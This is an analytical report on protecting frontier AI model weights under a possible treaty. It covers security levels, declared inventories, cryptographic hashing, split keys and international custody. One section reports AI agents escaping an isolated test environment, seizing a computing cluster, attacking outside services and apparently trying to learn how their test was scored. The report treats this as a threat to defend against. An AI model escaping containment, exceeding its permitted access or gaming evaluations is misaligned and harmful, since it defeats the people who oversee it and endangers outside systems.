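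Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, has since published a design with Anthropic for running models this way. Their paper covers only the period when a model is computing answers, so it wouldn't help a company that had left an unprotected backup elsewhere. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for some of their protection, and that vendors don't promise such chips will withstand physical attacks. A government that controls the building can open the machines, so confidential computing may protect a company from hackers long before it can reassure a treaty partner.

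Two-person approval prevents anyone from exporting weights, or changing the systems that guard them, on their own. A spy who has bribed one engineer or stolen one password therefore needs a second. The measure is cheap compared with new chips or buildings, and it also catches honest mistakes. But it offers no protection if an employer or a government has instructed both people to cooperate.

All four measures protect a large file but do little to protect the ideas behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 routes by which training methods could leak. Casual conversations, conference talks and weak procedures make some of these routes easy even for amateurs. A thief who gets the weights may also be able to work out some of the methods from them.

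### Building for the strongest attackers

Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of their SL5 standard in March 2026. They concentrated on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Under the draft, a developer would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves" on that network, each in a single building and running only software the developer had tested and signed. Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave. Anything larger, such as a whole model, would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Researchers and AI systems could run most experiments elsewhere on the network and send only the necessary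 requests to the enclave.

This design would slow development and might rule out some current methods. Training one model across several sites requires exchanging huge amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may become infeasible. They also don't know whether companies can vet their employees well enough without government help. Thiergart said in 2025 that American security clearances took too long for the industry and that many technical staff were not American citizens.

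The design also allows no connection to the outside world, so a developer couldn't use it to sell access to a model. Under a pause, companies would presumably want to keep selling access to the best existing models, the ones a thief would most want. RAND's 2026 design for inference centres partly addresses this problem, though it doesn't suit a mass-market service. A pause might make the RAND design's fixed software easier to accept, because companies would replace their models less often.

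Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. According to IFP, RAND estimates that a proof-of-concept centre would cost $37 million to $50 million and an enterprise-scale one $277 million to $345 million. The larger figure is in the same range as the cost of developing a single frontier model. IFP proposes that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and the government's centre for testing AI agree on guidelines for SL4 and SL5 and build a cluster at one of those levels. Companies could move especially sensitive weights there if necessary. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* had already proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

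The work under way is mostly preparation. The SL5 Task Force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to the MATS research programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found in February 2026 that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the American standards agency, listed talks on both the SL5 draft and an SL3 standard from RAND. NIST has also drafted its own guidance on AI data centre security.

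The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. IFP reports that OpenAI and Anthropic leaders have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. Even if both timetables hold, the strongest protection would arrive at about the same time as the models that most need it, which is a problem for anyone who wants security before an agreement.

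### AI agents as attackers

RAND's experts rated what attackers could do in 2024 and warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. Since then, AI has become much better at hacking. In May 2025, Thiergart cited as a milestone the use of OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. The British AI Security Institute's network tests have since shown how cheaply anyone can run a capable hacking model.

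IFP estimates that AI hacking ability doubles about every five months. At that rate, it would increase about 28-fold in two years. That wouldn't necessarily mean 28 times as many successful thefts, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws, and some of the nine categories of attack, such as physical break-ins and the recruitment of insiders, don't depend on hacking. But AI agents can already search for flaws, try stolen passwords and write convincing messages to employees at a scale that once needed a large team.

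More capable attackers make every security level harder to meet. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, so if AI lets them do what only intelligence services could do in 2024, a company will need some of the measures RAND listed under SL4 just to stay at SL3. A company that implemented only the measures on the 2024 list would fall to a lower level.

AI agents are also a threat from inside the developer's own systems. In July 2026, copies of an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of their isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that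 its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. IFP describes these breaches and a British case as similar to the OpenAI incident but less complex.

IFP's account of the incidents doesn't mention any copied weights, but the incidents are still a bad sign for weight security. Agents that take over a cluster may gain access to whatever it holds, which can include their own weights. These agents escaped, without a foreign state's help, from an environment that a leading developer had built to contain them. An intelligence service that could influence such agents, for example by planting instructions in the material they read, might not need a human insider.

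Isolation and limits on outgoing data work against AI agents as well as spies. Two-person approval needs more care, because AI agents that approve each other's requests are not independent judges. The 700 agents that joined one attack show how easily copies of the same model can fail together, so at least one approver should be a person with time to read the request.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft has no measures specific to such models. Thiergart doesn't expect containment to hold forever against an AI far more capable than people, and in her 2025 talk she described it as a way to buy time.

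### Finding out whether the defences work

The most informative evidence would come from attacks that companies commission on themselves. RAND's SL3 requires testing by an elite outside team with ample funding, access to the design and code, and the chance to act as a dishonest employee. SL4 adds repeated attempts to take the weights. A company could put a dummy file the size of a frontier model behind its real defences and let such a team, helped by the best AI agents, try for a year to get it out. If the team succeeded, the company's real weights would not be safe at that level.

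The company would learn less from a failed attempt to steal the weights than from a successful one, because a state can bring more people, more time, and methods the testers have never seen. Repeated failures by capable teams would still be much better evidence of security than a policy document, particularly if the testers published how far they got and how quickly the company noticed them.

Treaty partners would need to believe the results of security tests, but each would hesitate to let the other's specialists practise attacking its working defences. A prototype like the one IFP proposes, with no real weights inside, would be the easiest place for a joint test. Both governments could attack it and see the same result. But they would also learn how to attack every real site built to the same plan, so they might have to agree to share only the result and keep some details of each working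 site secret.

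## Declaring national and corporate inventories of weights

Before governments can check how well a treaty partner protects its models, they have to know which models it has. A declaration, in which a holder formally tells the other parties what it has, would give them that list. Restrictive treaties often start with declarations. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the Washington Naval Treaty, whose members handed over inventories of their large warships, and START I, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons. The draft would have parties declare chips but not weights.

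### What a useful declaration would contain

| Entry | What the holder would declare | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, date, number of weights and a digital fingerprint of the file | Recompute the fingerprint from the file |
| Training compute | Total FLOP, chips and dates | Compare with chip records and rerun parts of the training |
| Capabilities | Test results, including hacking and weapons knowledge | Repeat the tests on the declared file |
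| Copies | Every site and storage system that holds the weights | Visit the sites and examine the storage |
| Checkpoints | Each saved version that the holder has kept | Compare with the training logs |
| Derived models | Post-trained, compressed and distilled versions | Compare their weights, outputs and training records with the original's |
| Custodian | The organisation and officials responsible | Interview them |
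| Access records | Who used or exported the weights, and when | Look for gaps and match the records with staff accounts |

Relatively few models exceed MIRI's main training limit, so a list of the original models would be short. Their copies, checkpoints and variants would take up most of the declaration. A company that runs a model on 100,000 chips, at 16 chips per copy, has 6,250 copies in memory. Its software starts and stops them as demand changes, so any count would be out of date within minutes. It makes more sense to declare the sites where copies may exist and to give notice before adding a new one. MIRI's draft similarly requires chip owners to give 14 days' notice of any move and wait for approval.

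The declaration also needs a cut-off for which checkpoints and variants to include. A developer that saves a checkpoint every three hours during a 90-day run makes 720 of them and deletes most. The declaration could list the checkpoints the developer keeps and include a record of the deletions, though proving a deletion is a separate problem. For variants, it might reasonably cover any version that leaves the developer's guarded servers or has had more than a set amount of post-training.

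The training-run report in Article IV of the treaty draft that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would supply much of the information needed to inventory new models. Like the report in MIRI's later version, it covers code, data, compute and checkpoints, but it doesn't require the developer to state where it keeps copies of the weights afterwards.

### Reporting to one's own government and to a rival

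A company that lies in reports to its own government can face fines, searches and testimony under oath. Barnett recommends that governments protect employees who expose violations and require companies to report capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles. He also suggests audits, interviews, or inspectors stationed permanently at the company, as at American nuclear power plants. His list doesn't include holdings of weights, but the same inspectors could check them.

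A company can be compelled to report to its government, but a government reporting to a rival faces no such compulsion. It would compile its national inventory from the companies' reports and add any models held by its armed forces and intelligence agencies, which outsiders know least about. The rival could check only what that government let it see and what its own spies found. A company might hide a copy from its government or forget an old backup. It would be worse for a treaty if the government ordered a company to make an extra copy and left it off the list, because the authority responsible for checking the company would itself be cheating.

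The proposals therefore start with less sensitive information. On MIRI's gradual path, the United States and China would regularly exchange information that leaves out the weights, and would give each other advance notice of major training runs. Barnett suggests exchanging the locations of large data centres and updates on what companies' internal models can do.

Inspectors who find a violation also have to decide whether to blame the company or its host government. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government could reasonably be expected to notice violations on its territory before foreign inspectors do. A government that stays silent therefore looks complicit, while reporting the violation shifts suspicion to the company. This reasoning applies better to hidden data centres than to hidden copies of weights, because an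 honest government could easily miss a portable drive.

### Committing to a file without showing it

A holder can identify a model without handing over its weights by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, gives a 64-character code for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a large file from its hash or to make two different files with the same hash. An inspector can therefore detect whether a developer has swapped the file since publishing its hash by recomputing the hash on site, using a machine that both sides trust. This takes about eight minutes for a one-terabyte file at two gigabytes per second.

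A government could commit to its whole inventory in the same way, by publishing a hash of every entry and revealing each entry only when an inspection reached it. It would have to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, since a rival could otherwise hash likely guesses, such as a model's name and a city, and see which ones matched. Adding a random number to the weights before hashing them helps too, because without it a thief could use the published hash to confirm that a stolen copy was complete.

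Hashes don't show whether two sets of weights are almost the same. A model with a single weight could be stored as a file that contains only the character 1, and its SHA-256 hash would begin 6b86b273. Changing the weight to 2 gives a hash that begins d4735e3a, which has no visible relation to the first. Changing one weight in a trillion would also give a completely different hash, though the model's answers would hardly change.

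A hash of a weight file matches only an exact copy. Post-training changes many of the weights, compression rounds them, and even saving them in another number format produces a different file. A developer could hash each layer separately, so that a variant with only its last layers retrained would still match in the others. But someone trying to cheat could defeat this by adding a tiny random amount to every weight. An add-on leaves the original file untouched, so the hash still matches even if the add-on removes the model's refusals. Each add-on therefore needs its own entry in the inventory.

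Inspectors would need the suspect file itself to recognise an altered copy, because they would have to check it for a watermark or compare the weights directly. If they could only prompt the model, they would have the kind of evidence that experts disagreed about in the case of Kimi K3.

The hash also doesn't show what the file does. A holder could publish the hash of a weaker model under the name of a stronger one, or the hash of a terabyte of random numbers. Inspectors would still have to run and test the declared file.

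### Why a checked list can still be incomplete

Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that a declaration is accurate from checking that it is complete. Inspectors have to do both, because a cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker. Examining the listed items very thoroughly adds little if the search for unlisted ones is poor.

Accuracy is the easier of the two because inspectors can take samples. If a developer divides its training log into many short segments and falsifies 5% of them, inspectors who rerun 50 at random have about a 92% chance of hitting a false one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The reruns won't reproduce the weights exactly, because chips combine and round numbers in slightly different orders, so inspectors would look for a close match rather than an identical hash. MIRI's draft lists rerunning declared work among its methods for checking how owners use their chips.

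Inspectors can't use sampling to confirm that an inventory is complete, because undeclared copies aren't on the list they sample from. A computer may log the copying of a file, but an administrator with full control of the machine can switch off the logging, edit the record, or copy the weights from a backup that never appeared in the log. An inspector could examine every disk at every declared site, find exactly the files on the list, and still not know whether someone had taken away a drive holding another copy a month earlier.

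Baker and colleagues built their framework on accounting for computing power partly because stored data takes up so little space. They define large-scale use as thousands of advanced chips working for months, and most of the methods they review are too coarse for anything much smaller. They think two of their six sets of methods, chips that record their own activity and devices that monitor the connections between chips, might cover small deployments. Such hardware could keep the weights encrypted so that only other monitored chips could unlock them.

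That approach would suit models that haven't been trained yet. If inspectors watched a model from its first training step, they could in principle account for every copy. Barnett warns that even tamper-proof logs could miss copies, because someone could recover the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off, and the developer is better placed to do this than any outsider. For models trained years before an agreement, nobody can trace every copy that employees, contractors and backup systems made.

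### Indirect evidence of missing models

Inspectors can use chip records to estimate the maximum number of undeclared models a developer could have trained. A company that ran 100,000 H100s for a year at 40% of their top speed performed about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If its declared work accounts for 95% of that, the unexplained remainder is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for about 20 training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Inspectors would need very precise accounts to rule out even one such run. Chip records also don't show whether weights have been copied.

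Training logs can reveal undeclared checkpoints. If a log records a checkpoint saved on 3 March that the declaration omits, the holder has to explain where it went. Logs from data-centre networks might also show a transfer of about a terabyte to an undeclared address. Both kinds of log are most useful for catching careless holders.

People are a better source. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart judge interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective and note that both have strong precedent. These methods work less well when fewer people know the secret. If each insider had an independent 10% chance of speaking up in a given year, a secret project with 100 staff would almost certainly be exposed that year, while a group of five would have a 59% chance of staying hidden. One engineer with the weights on a drive might never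 be discovered. Baker and colleagues expect methods that rely on staff to be weak against small deployments for the same reason.

Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility of designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. A hidden copy of such a model would be less useful to its holder, at least until the holder trained the refusal away.

National intelligence services, which MIRI's plan also relies on, may find undeclared copies of weights that inspectors can't. Satellites can find a data centre, but an intercepted message or a defector is more likely to reveal a hidden file. A government that learned of a copy this way might not want to disclose its source.

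### Laws that already require some reporting

The closest legal precedent is Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The threshold was above the estimated compute of any model on the market at the time of the proposal, so the duty to report on weights covered hardly any models.

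The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or when the developer learns that it will. The documentation the Act requires includes the model's size, training compute and test results. A voluntary code of practice asks companies to keep a secure internal registry of the devices and locations where they store unreleased weights. This registry is nearly the corporate inventory a treaty would need, but it stays inside the company.

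Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. They must also tell the state about an exfiltration if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model and use it quietly without triggering that duty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. None of these laws requires a company to tell its government how many copies it has, or provides for exchanging the information with another country.

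### What happened to earlier declarations

Arms-control declarations have worked best where the other side could check them independently. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos and bombers, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I. Declarations still depended on politics. Under New START, the treaty's successor, Washington and Moscow updated their declarations twice a year until Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

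Syria's chemical weapons are a better comparison for model weights because Syria wanted to hide them and outsiders couldn't count them from above. In 2013, under the threat of American air strikes, Syria agreed to declare and give up its stockpile. It declared 27 production facilities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified that all of them were destroyed. Other countries destroyed the chemicals that Syria shipped abroad in 2014. The declaration was accurate about the items it listed.

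The OPCW found so many gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration that in April 2014 it set up a Declaration Assessment Team to examine them. According to Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022), Syria had by then amended the declaration 17 times, and 20 of 24 disputed issues were still open. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the OPCW's 152nd monthly report on the subject, states that the declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme.

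The search moved much faster after Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024. The new government gave inspectors access to witnesses and more than 100,000 documents, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared munitions. Syria added 42 aerial bombs to its declaration, and in August inspectors verified their destruction, the first such verification since 2014, according to the Syrian state agency SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*. Even with a cooperative government, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone could account for them.

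Inspectors knew early on that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete because its details were inconsistent, but for more than a decade they couldn't complete it against the government's will. Hidden weights would probably be harder to find. OPCW laboratories found a chemical warfare agent in the contents of deteriorated barrels buried in the soil. A copy of the weights that someone has moved and then erased leaves nothing comparable to sample. The Syrian programme also needed munitions, storage sites and many trained people, any of which could reveal it.

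### What an inventory costs its holders

A list of sites, custodians and storage systems would help thieves, who now have to find this information themselves. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped with targeting. But knowing where a missile is doesn't let anyone copy it. A government could limit the danger by giving its rival only hashes and the number of sites, and keeping the access records on the premises for inspectors to read. Less detail would give inspectors fewer contradictions to find, though, and contradictions exposed Syria. The inspections could also leak secrets.

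An accurate inventory would also show how far ahead the leader is. Companies have unreleased models, and a list of those models' test scores would give a rival a better estimate of the gap than public products do. This might reassure a government that had overestimated the gap, but it might equally lead one that had felt secure to start a secret project or steal the best model on the list.

Some critics of existing models may object that listing them makes holding them seem legitimate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear-armed states and asked all others to forgo nuclear weapons, and a register of permitted frontier models could give a few American and Chinese companies a similar status. Whether it does depends on the treaty's purpose in requiring the list. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons so that they can be destroyed, and declaring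 them gives no right to keep them.

However, the Convention's approach gives holders a strong reason to lie, because they must destroy any weapon they declare. A treaty that let holders keep what they declared, under guard, would probably produce more complete lists than one that ordered destruction. It would also need to allow honest corrections without penalty for a while, since companies will keep finding backups they had forgotten.

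### What a partial inventory can still do

Even an incomplete inventory makes a breach simple to establish if it has a closing date. If inspectors or spies then find an unlisted model above the threshold, the holder is in breach and can't claim that it was an old file nobody had asked about. The holder also has to keep an undeclared model out of every monitored data centre, which limits the model to work a small hidden cluster can do.

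A running record of hashes would help with disputes like the one over Kimi K3. If Moonshot had published the hash of each checkpoint as it trained, it could have privately shown inspectors the matching files and established which stages of training came before Fable was available. The record would not have shown whether Moonshot had used answers from an earlier Claude model.

Governments with only a partial inventory can't promise each other that no unlisted copy of a dangerous model exists. An agreement that depends on that promise needs controls on the chips that could run a hidden copy.

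A trial could measure how many copies an inventory misses. An AI company would inventory one of its older models, and outside auditors would search for copies the company had overlooked. A few employees, with management's approval, would then hide ten altered copies, and the auditors would look for them using only chip records, logs and interviews. If the auditors found most of the forgotten copies but hardly any of the hidden ones, governments could use inventories to manage the copies that holders admit to having, but would have no basis for a treaty banning possession. Governments would learn more from the same trial at a military laboratory, but few would allow it.

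## Placing weights in international custody

An inventory lists the models a treaty partner admits to having, but the partner can still run them whenever it likes. Governments that don't want to rely on a promise not to run them could require escrow, in which a third party, or several parties jointly, control the weights or the keys that unlock them. No government is known to have placed a frontier model in escrow. The published proposals cover only parts of an escrow scheme, but together they suggest four designs.

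| Design | Where the weights are | What it takes to run the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| International vault | With a treaty body, which holds the only permitted copies | The body runs the model for approved users | One theft could expose every model |
| Sealed storage | In the owner's country, under foreign seals and cameras | Inspectors open the seal | The owner's government controls the building |
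| Licensed chips | On the owner's chips | Several parties renew the chips' licence | The weights might be copied to chips without a lock |
| Split key | Anywhere, in encrypted form | Enough key holders combine their shares | The weights are readable while they run |

An international vault would work like a cloud service, with approved users sending requests to the treaty body and receiving answers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers two ways to provide access to a model that the United States and its allies would train together. Users could query it remotely in the same way, or the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country. Local copies could answer faster, but every site that held one would need to be guarded.

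Keeping all the weights in one vault concentrates the risk of theft, but that isn't always worse than spreading them across sites. If each site had an independent 5% chance of a successful theft in a given year, twenty models at twenty sites would have a 64% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), while a single vault would have a 5% chance of losing all twenty. If one stolen model is enough to do the harm, the vault is much safer under these assumptions. But it would also be the most attractive target, so its chance of a theft would probably be higher than any single company's.

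Sealed storage copies the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, according to the commentary in MIRI's draft agreement. Weights would have to be sealed on a disconnected machine or drive, since someone could otherwise copy them over a network without disturbing the seal. A government that broke the seal could copy the file within hours. Sealing therefore warns the other parties but doesn't stop the owner from copying the weights, and it suits only models that nobody needs to use.

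Licensed chips would let the owner keep running a model for as long as other parties agreed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which each licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. Once that is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. MIRI's commentary suggests fitting new chips with locks that need approval from several countries, so that if one country left the agreement, the others could disable its chips.

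A licence that only counts operations would let a chip run a stolen model as easily as a permitted one. To keep a model in custody, the chip would also have to hold the only key to that model's weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes encrypting a model so that only named chips can decrypt it, in which case inspectors would also know where the model can run. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would withstand a physical attack on the chips without substantial hardening.

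A treaty might also struggle to enforce such licences. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates licensing and off-switches as weaker tools under an international agreement than within one country, because domestic law would still govern how each provider applies them. A chip that needs a foreign government's key would partly avoid this problem, since that government could withhold the key without needing a court or regulator in the owner's country to act.

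### Splitting a key with a straight line

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with a short key can read it. Whoever has that key controls the weights, however many encrypted copies exist. Parties that don't trust one another can divide the key with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Take a key that is the single number 5. A device picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x. All sums are modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts, so 11 becomes 0 and 14 becomes 3. Party A gets the line's height at x = 1, B at x = 2 and C at x = 3:

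A: 5 + 3 × 1 = 8
B: 5 + 3 × 2 = 11, which becomes 0
C: 5 + 3 × 3 = 14, which becomes 3

Two points determine a line, so any two parties can work out where it crosses x = 0, and that height is the key.

| Parties | Slope | Key |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 − 8 = −8, which is 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| A and C | (3 − 8) ÷ 2 = −5 ÷ 2, which is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| B and C | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 2 × 3 = −6, which is 5 |

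A party on its own learns nothing about the key. Party A knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would be 8. If it were 1, the slope would be 7, and so on up to a key of 10, where the slope would be 9. Each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the device picked the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. The same holds for real keys, which have about 10⁷⁷ possible values instead of eleven.

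The parties can choose how many shares are needed to rebuild the key. Requiring more shares makes theft harder but makes it easier for one party to block everyone else. In the table, each holder has an assumed 10% chance of having its share stolen in a year and an assumed 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to supply it when asked.

| Shares needed | Chance that thieves get enough shares | Chance that the key is unavailable |
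|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

These figures hold only if the holders fail independently. Three agencies that use the same security product, or answer to allied governments, may fail together. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about split keys for identity records in China. It describes the independence of state-appointed holders as "institutional, not mathematical". It also lists the practical burdens of replacing shares regularly, recovering lost ones, and coping when too few holders respond.

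### The moment the weights are readable

Splitting the key into shares protects it only until someone uses it. To run the model, two parties have to combine their shares on some computer, which then holds the key and the readable weights. Whoever controls that computer can copy both. Changing the key afterwards doesn't help, because the copied key still decrypts every old encrypted copy of the weights.

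Custody therefore needs a stricter form of confidential computing, in which the hardware receives the key shares directly and rebuilds the key internally. The hardware would have to release only the model's answers and erase the key if anyone opened the case, while housed in a building that one of the parties controls.

A small trial shows that part of this works. The non-profit OpenMined ran a test with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) in which a sealed processor area of this kind held both an Anthropic model and the institute's confidential biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that neither side saw the other's material and that the evaluation took under two hours after setup. The two sides were cooperating, though, and had no reason to attack the machine.

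Rival governments would also worry that whoever designed the hardware had hidden a backdoor in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that each bloc could build its own security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. They suggest that this might raise the cost of the protections from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. They also suggest that the blocs could nest their protective casings one inside the other.

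Custody is much harder to protect with production checks than a training cap is. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, inspectors would take apart and test about one device in a thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered devices into the supply, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This makes the test useful for enforcing a training cap, since breaking the cap would take a large number of altered chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model may require compromising only one device, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking it.

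Scher and Thiergart mention a way to avoid keeping the whole model in one place. One internationally monitored data centre would hold a small but necessary part, such as a single layer, and the country would run the rest itself, so no party would have the complete file. But generating each token (a word or piece of a word) would require a round trip to the monitored centre. If that took a tenth of a second, each conversation would run at no more than ten tokens per second. A party that had everything except one layer might also be able to train a replacement for it.

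### Copies made before the deposit

All four designs protect only the copies the owner hands over. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer has no control over copies that others have downloaded. A treaty body would likewise have no control over a copy the owner kept, and the owner would have given up nothing, however secure the vault.

To accept a deposit as the only copy, the other parties would need a complete history of every device that had ever held readable weights. The history would have to show that no device had left without inspection and that no outgoing network transfer had been large enough to contain a compressed copy of the weights. An inventory can't supply this history for older models.

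Custody is more promising for new models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) discusses "model locking", which means encrypting the weights from the training stage onwards and having a central or multilateral body issue the keys. If that worked, there would be no readable copy from before the deposit. It wouldn't stop misuse by people at the developer who had permission to use the model.

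But a strict halt produces no new frontier models to lock. Under MIRI's plan, the best evidence that no other copy exists would be available only for models too weak to need custody, not for the stronger ones that companies had already trained. Locking weights from the start would be much more useful under Plan A, in which companies keep training stronger models at inspected sites.

### The checkpoint duty in MIRI's draft

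Among draft treaties, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes closest to an international vault. It would require checkpoints of new models below the training cap, including the final model, to be handed over on request. Its technical body would use them to judge whether the limits need to change.

The article on training has only one sentence on the security of these files, which states that the body "will maintain robust security practices." A later article promises steps to protect sensitive information and denies countries access to models they didn't train, unless the owner agrees. The draft doesn't specify a security level or a date for deleting or returning a checkpoint. It also forbids inspectors to remove storage devices or data from a training site, so it isn't clear how the body would get access to a checkpoint, unless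 its staff examined it on site. The draft leaves the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex.

This is a modest risk while the models are weak. But the body could end up with models from every member country, and algorithmic progress would make those below the cap stronger over time. If governments extended the duty to existing frontier models, as a custody scheme would require, the single sentence on security would have to become a detailed standard, probably at SL5, and the attackers would include the body's own members.

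### Why keep a dangerous model at all

When a model is too dangerous for its owner to keep, custody appeals to governments partly because, unlike destruction, it is reversible. If they discover that they set the limit too low, or that a country outside the agreement is catching up, they can put the model back into use at once. Governments have likewise kept the last known stocks of smallpox virus in two laboratories instead of destroying them.

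Defenders may also need the model. A treaty body could run it to find software flaws for hospitals or power companies without releasing the weights. Researchers could study how a dangerous model deceives its testers, or check whether a new safety method works on it. A weaker model could not easily serve these purposes, but each use makes the weights readable for a while.

A government that ordered a company to destroy an expensive model would probably face a claim for compensation. The company would have less to claim if the model went into custody instead, because it could keep ownership and perhaps earn fees from approved uses. MIRI's commentary raises a comparable problem for chips, which the American government could take under the Fifth Amendment if it paid their owners.

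Reversibility weakens custody, because a country that can get its model back hasn't really given it up, and rivals will plan accordingly. Countries without a frontier developer have a different reason to object. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises them to keep open weights they have obtained lawfully, along with the means to run them, instead of relying on continued access to someone else's service. The sudden loss of Fable in June would make that advice persuasive to many governments, and a treaty body that could also cut them off might not reassure them.

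### Who may authorise use

Choosing how many shares are needed to unlock a model is a political decision. If the United States, China and a treaty body each held one share and any two were enough, either country could unlock a model with the body's help, over the other's objection. Control over the body's director would then matter a great deal. If both countries had to agree, as they would for most decisions in MIRI's draft, neither could be outvoted, but either could block the other from using its own model to defend against a cyberattack.

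For changes to the rules built into chips, Aarne and Petrie treat unanimous approval as the safeguard against abuse and a large majority as the alternative. They also propose basic rules to fall back on when nobody can agree. Custody could work similarly. The parties would approve in advance a narrow list of uses, such as repairing software for public infrastructure, that the custodian could start without a vote. Any other use would need both countries' consent, which would expire after a few weeks.

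The list of permitted uses has to be short, because a vague entry lets the custodian decide what is allowed. "Cyber defence", for example, could cover searching a rival's systems for weaknesses. Both countries would want to read the requests and answers afterwards, while the users, including armed forces, would want to keep them secret.

### What happens when a country leaves

Most arms-control treaties let a member withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a first term of five years and a right to leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before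 it was finished. Four months is a short notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. One reason is North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 under the clause for extraordinary events. Other members still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid.

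Finke doesn't discuss weights in custody, and the reasoning behind the four months doesn't transfer to them. A data centre takes months to build, but a returned model can be running the same day. The parties could release it at one of three times:

| Return of the deposit | Effect on the country leaving | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|
| When it gives notice | It gets its best model at once, while still formally a member | They learn of the danger as it begins |
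| When the notice period ends | It must wait four months | They can prepare, and perhaps train an equivalent |
| Some years after it leaves, or never | It has less to gain from leaving, and less reason to make an honest deposit | They keep the most protection |

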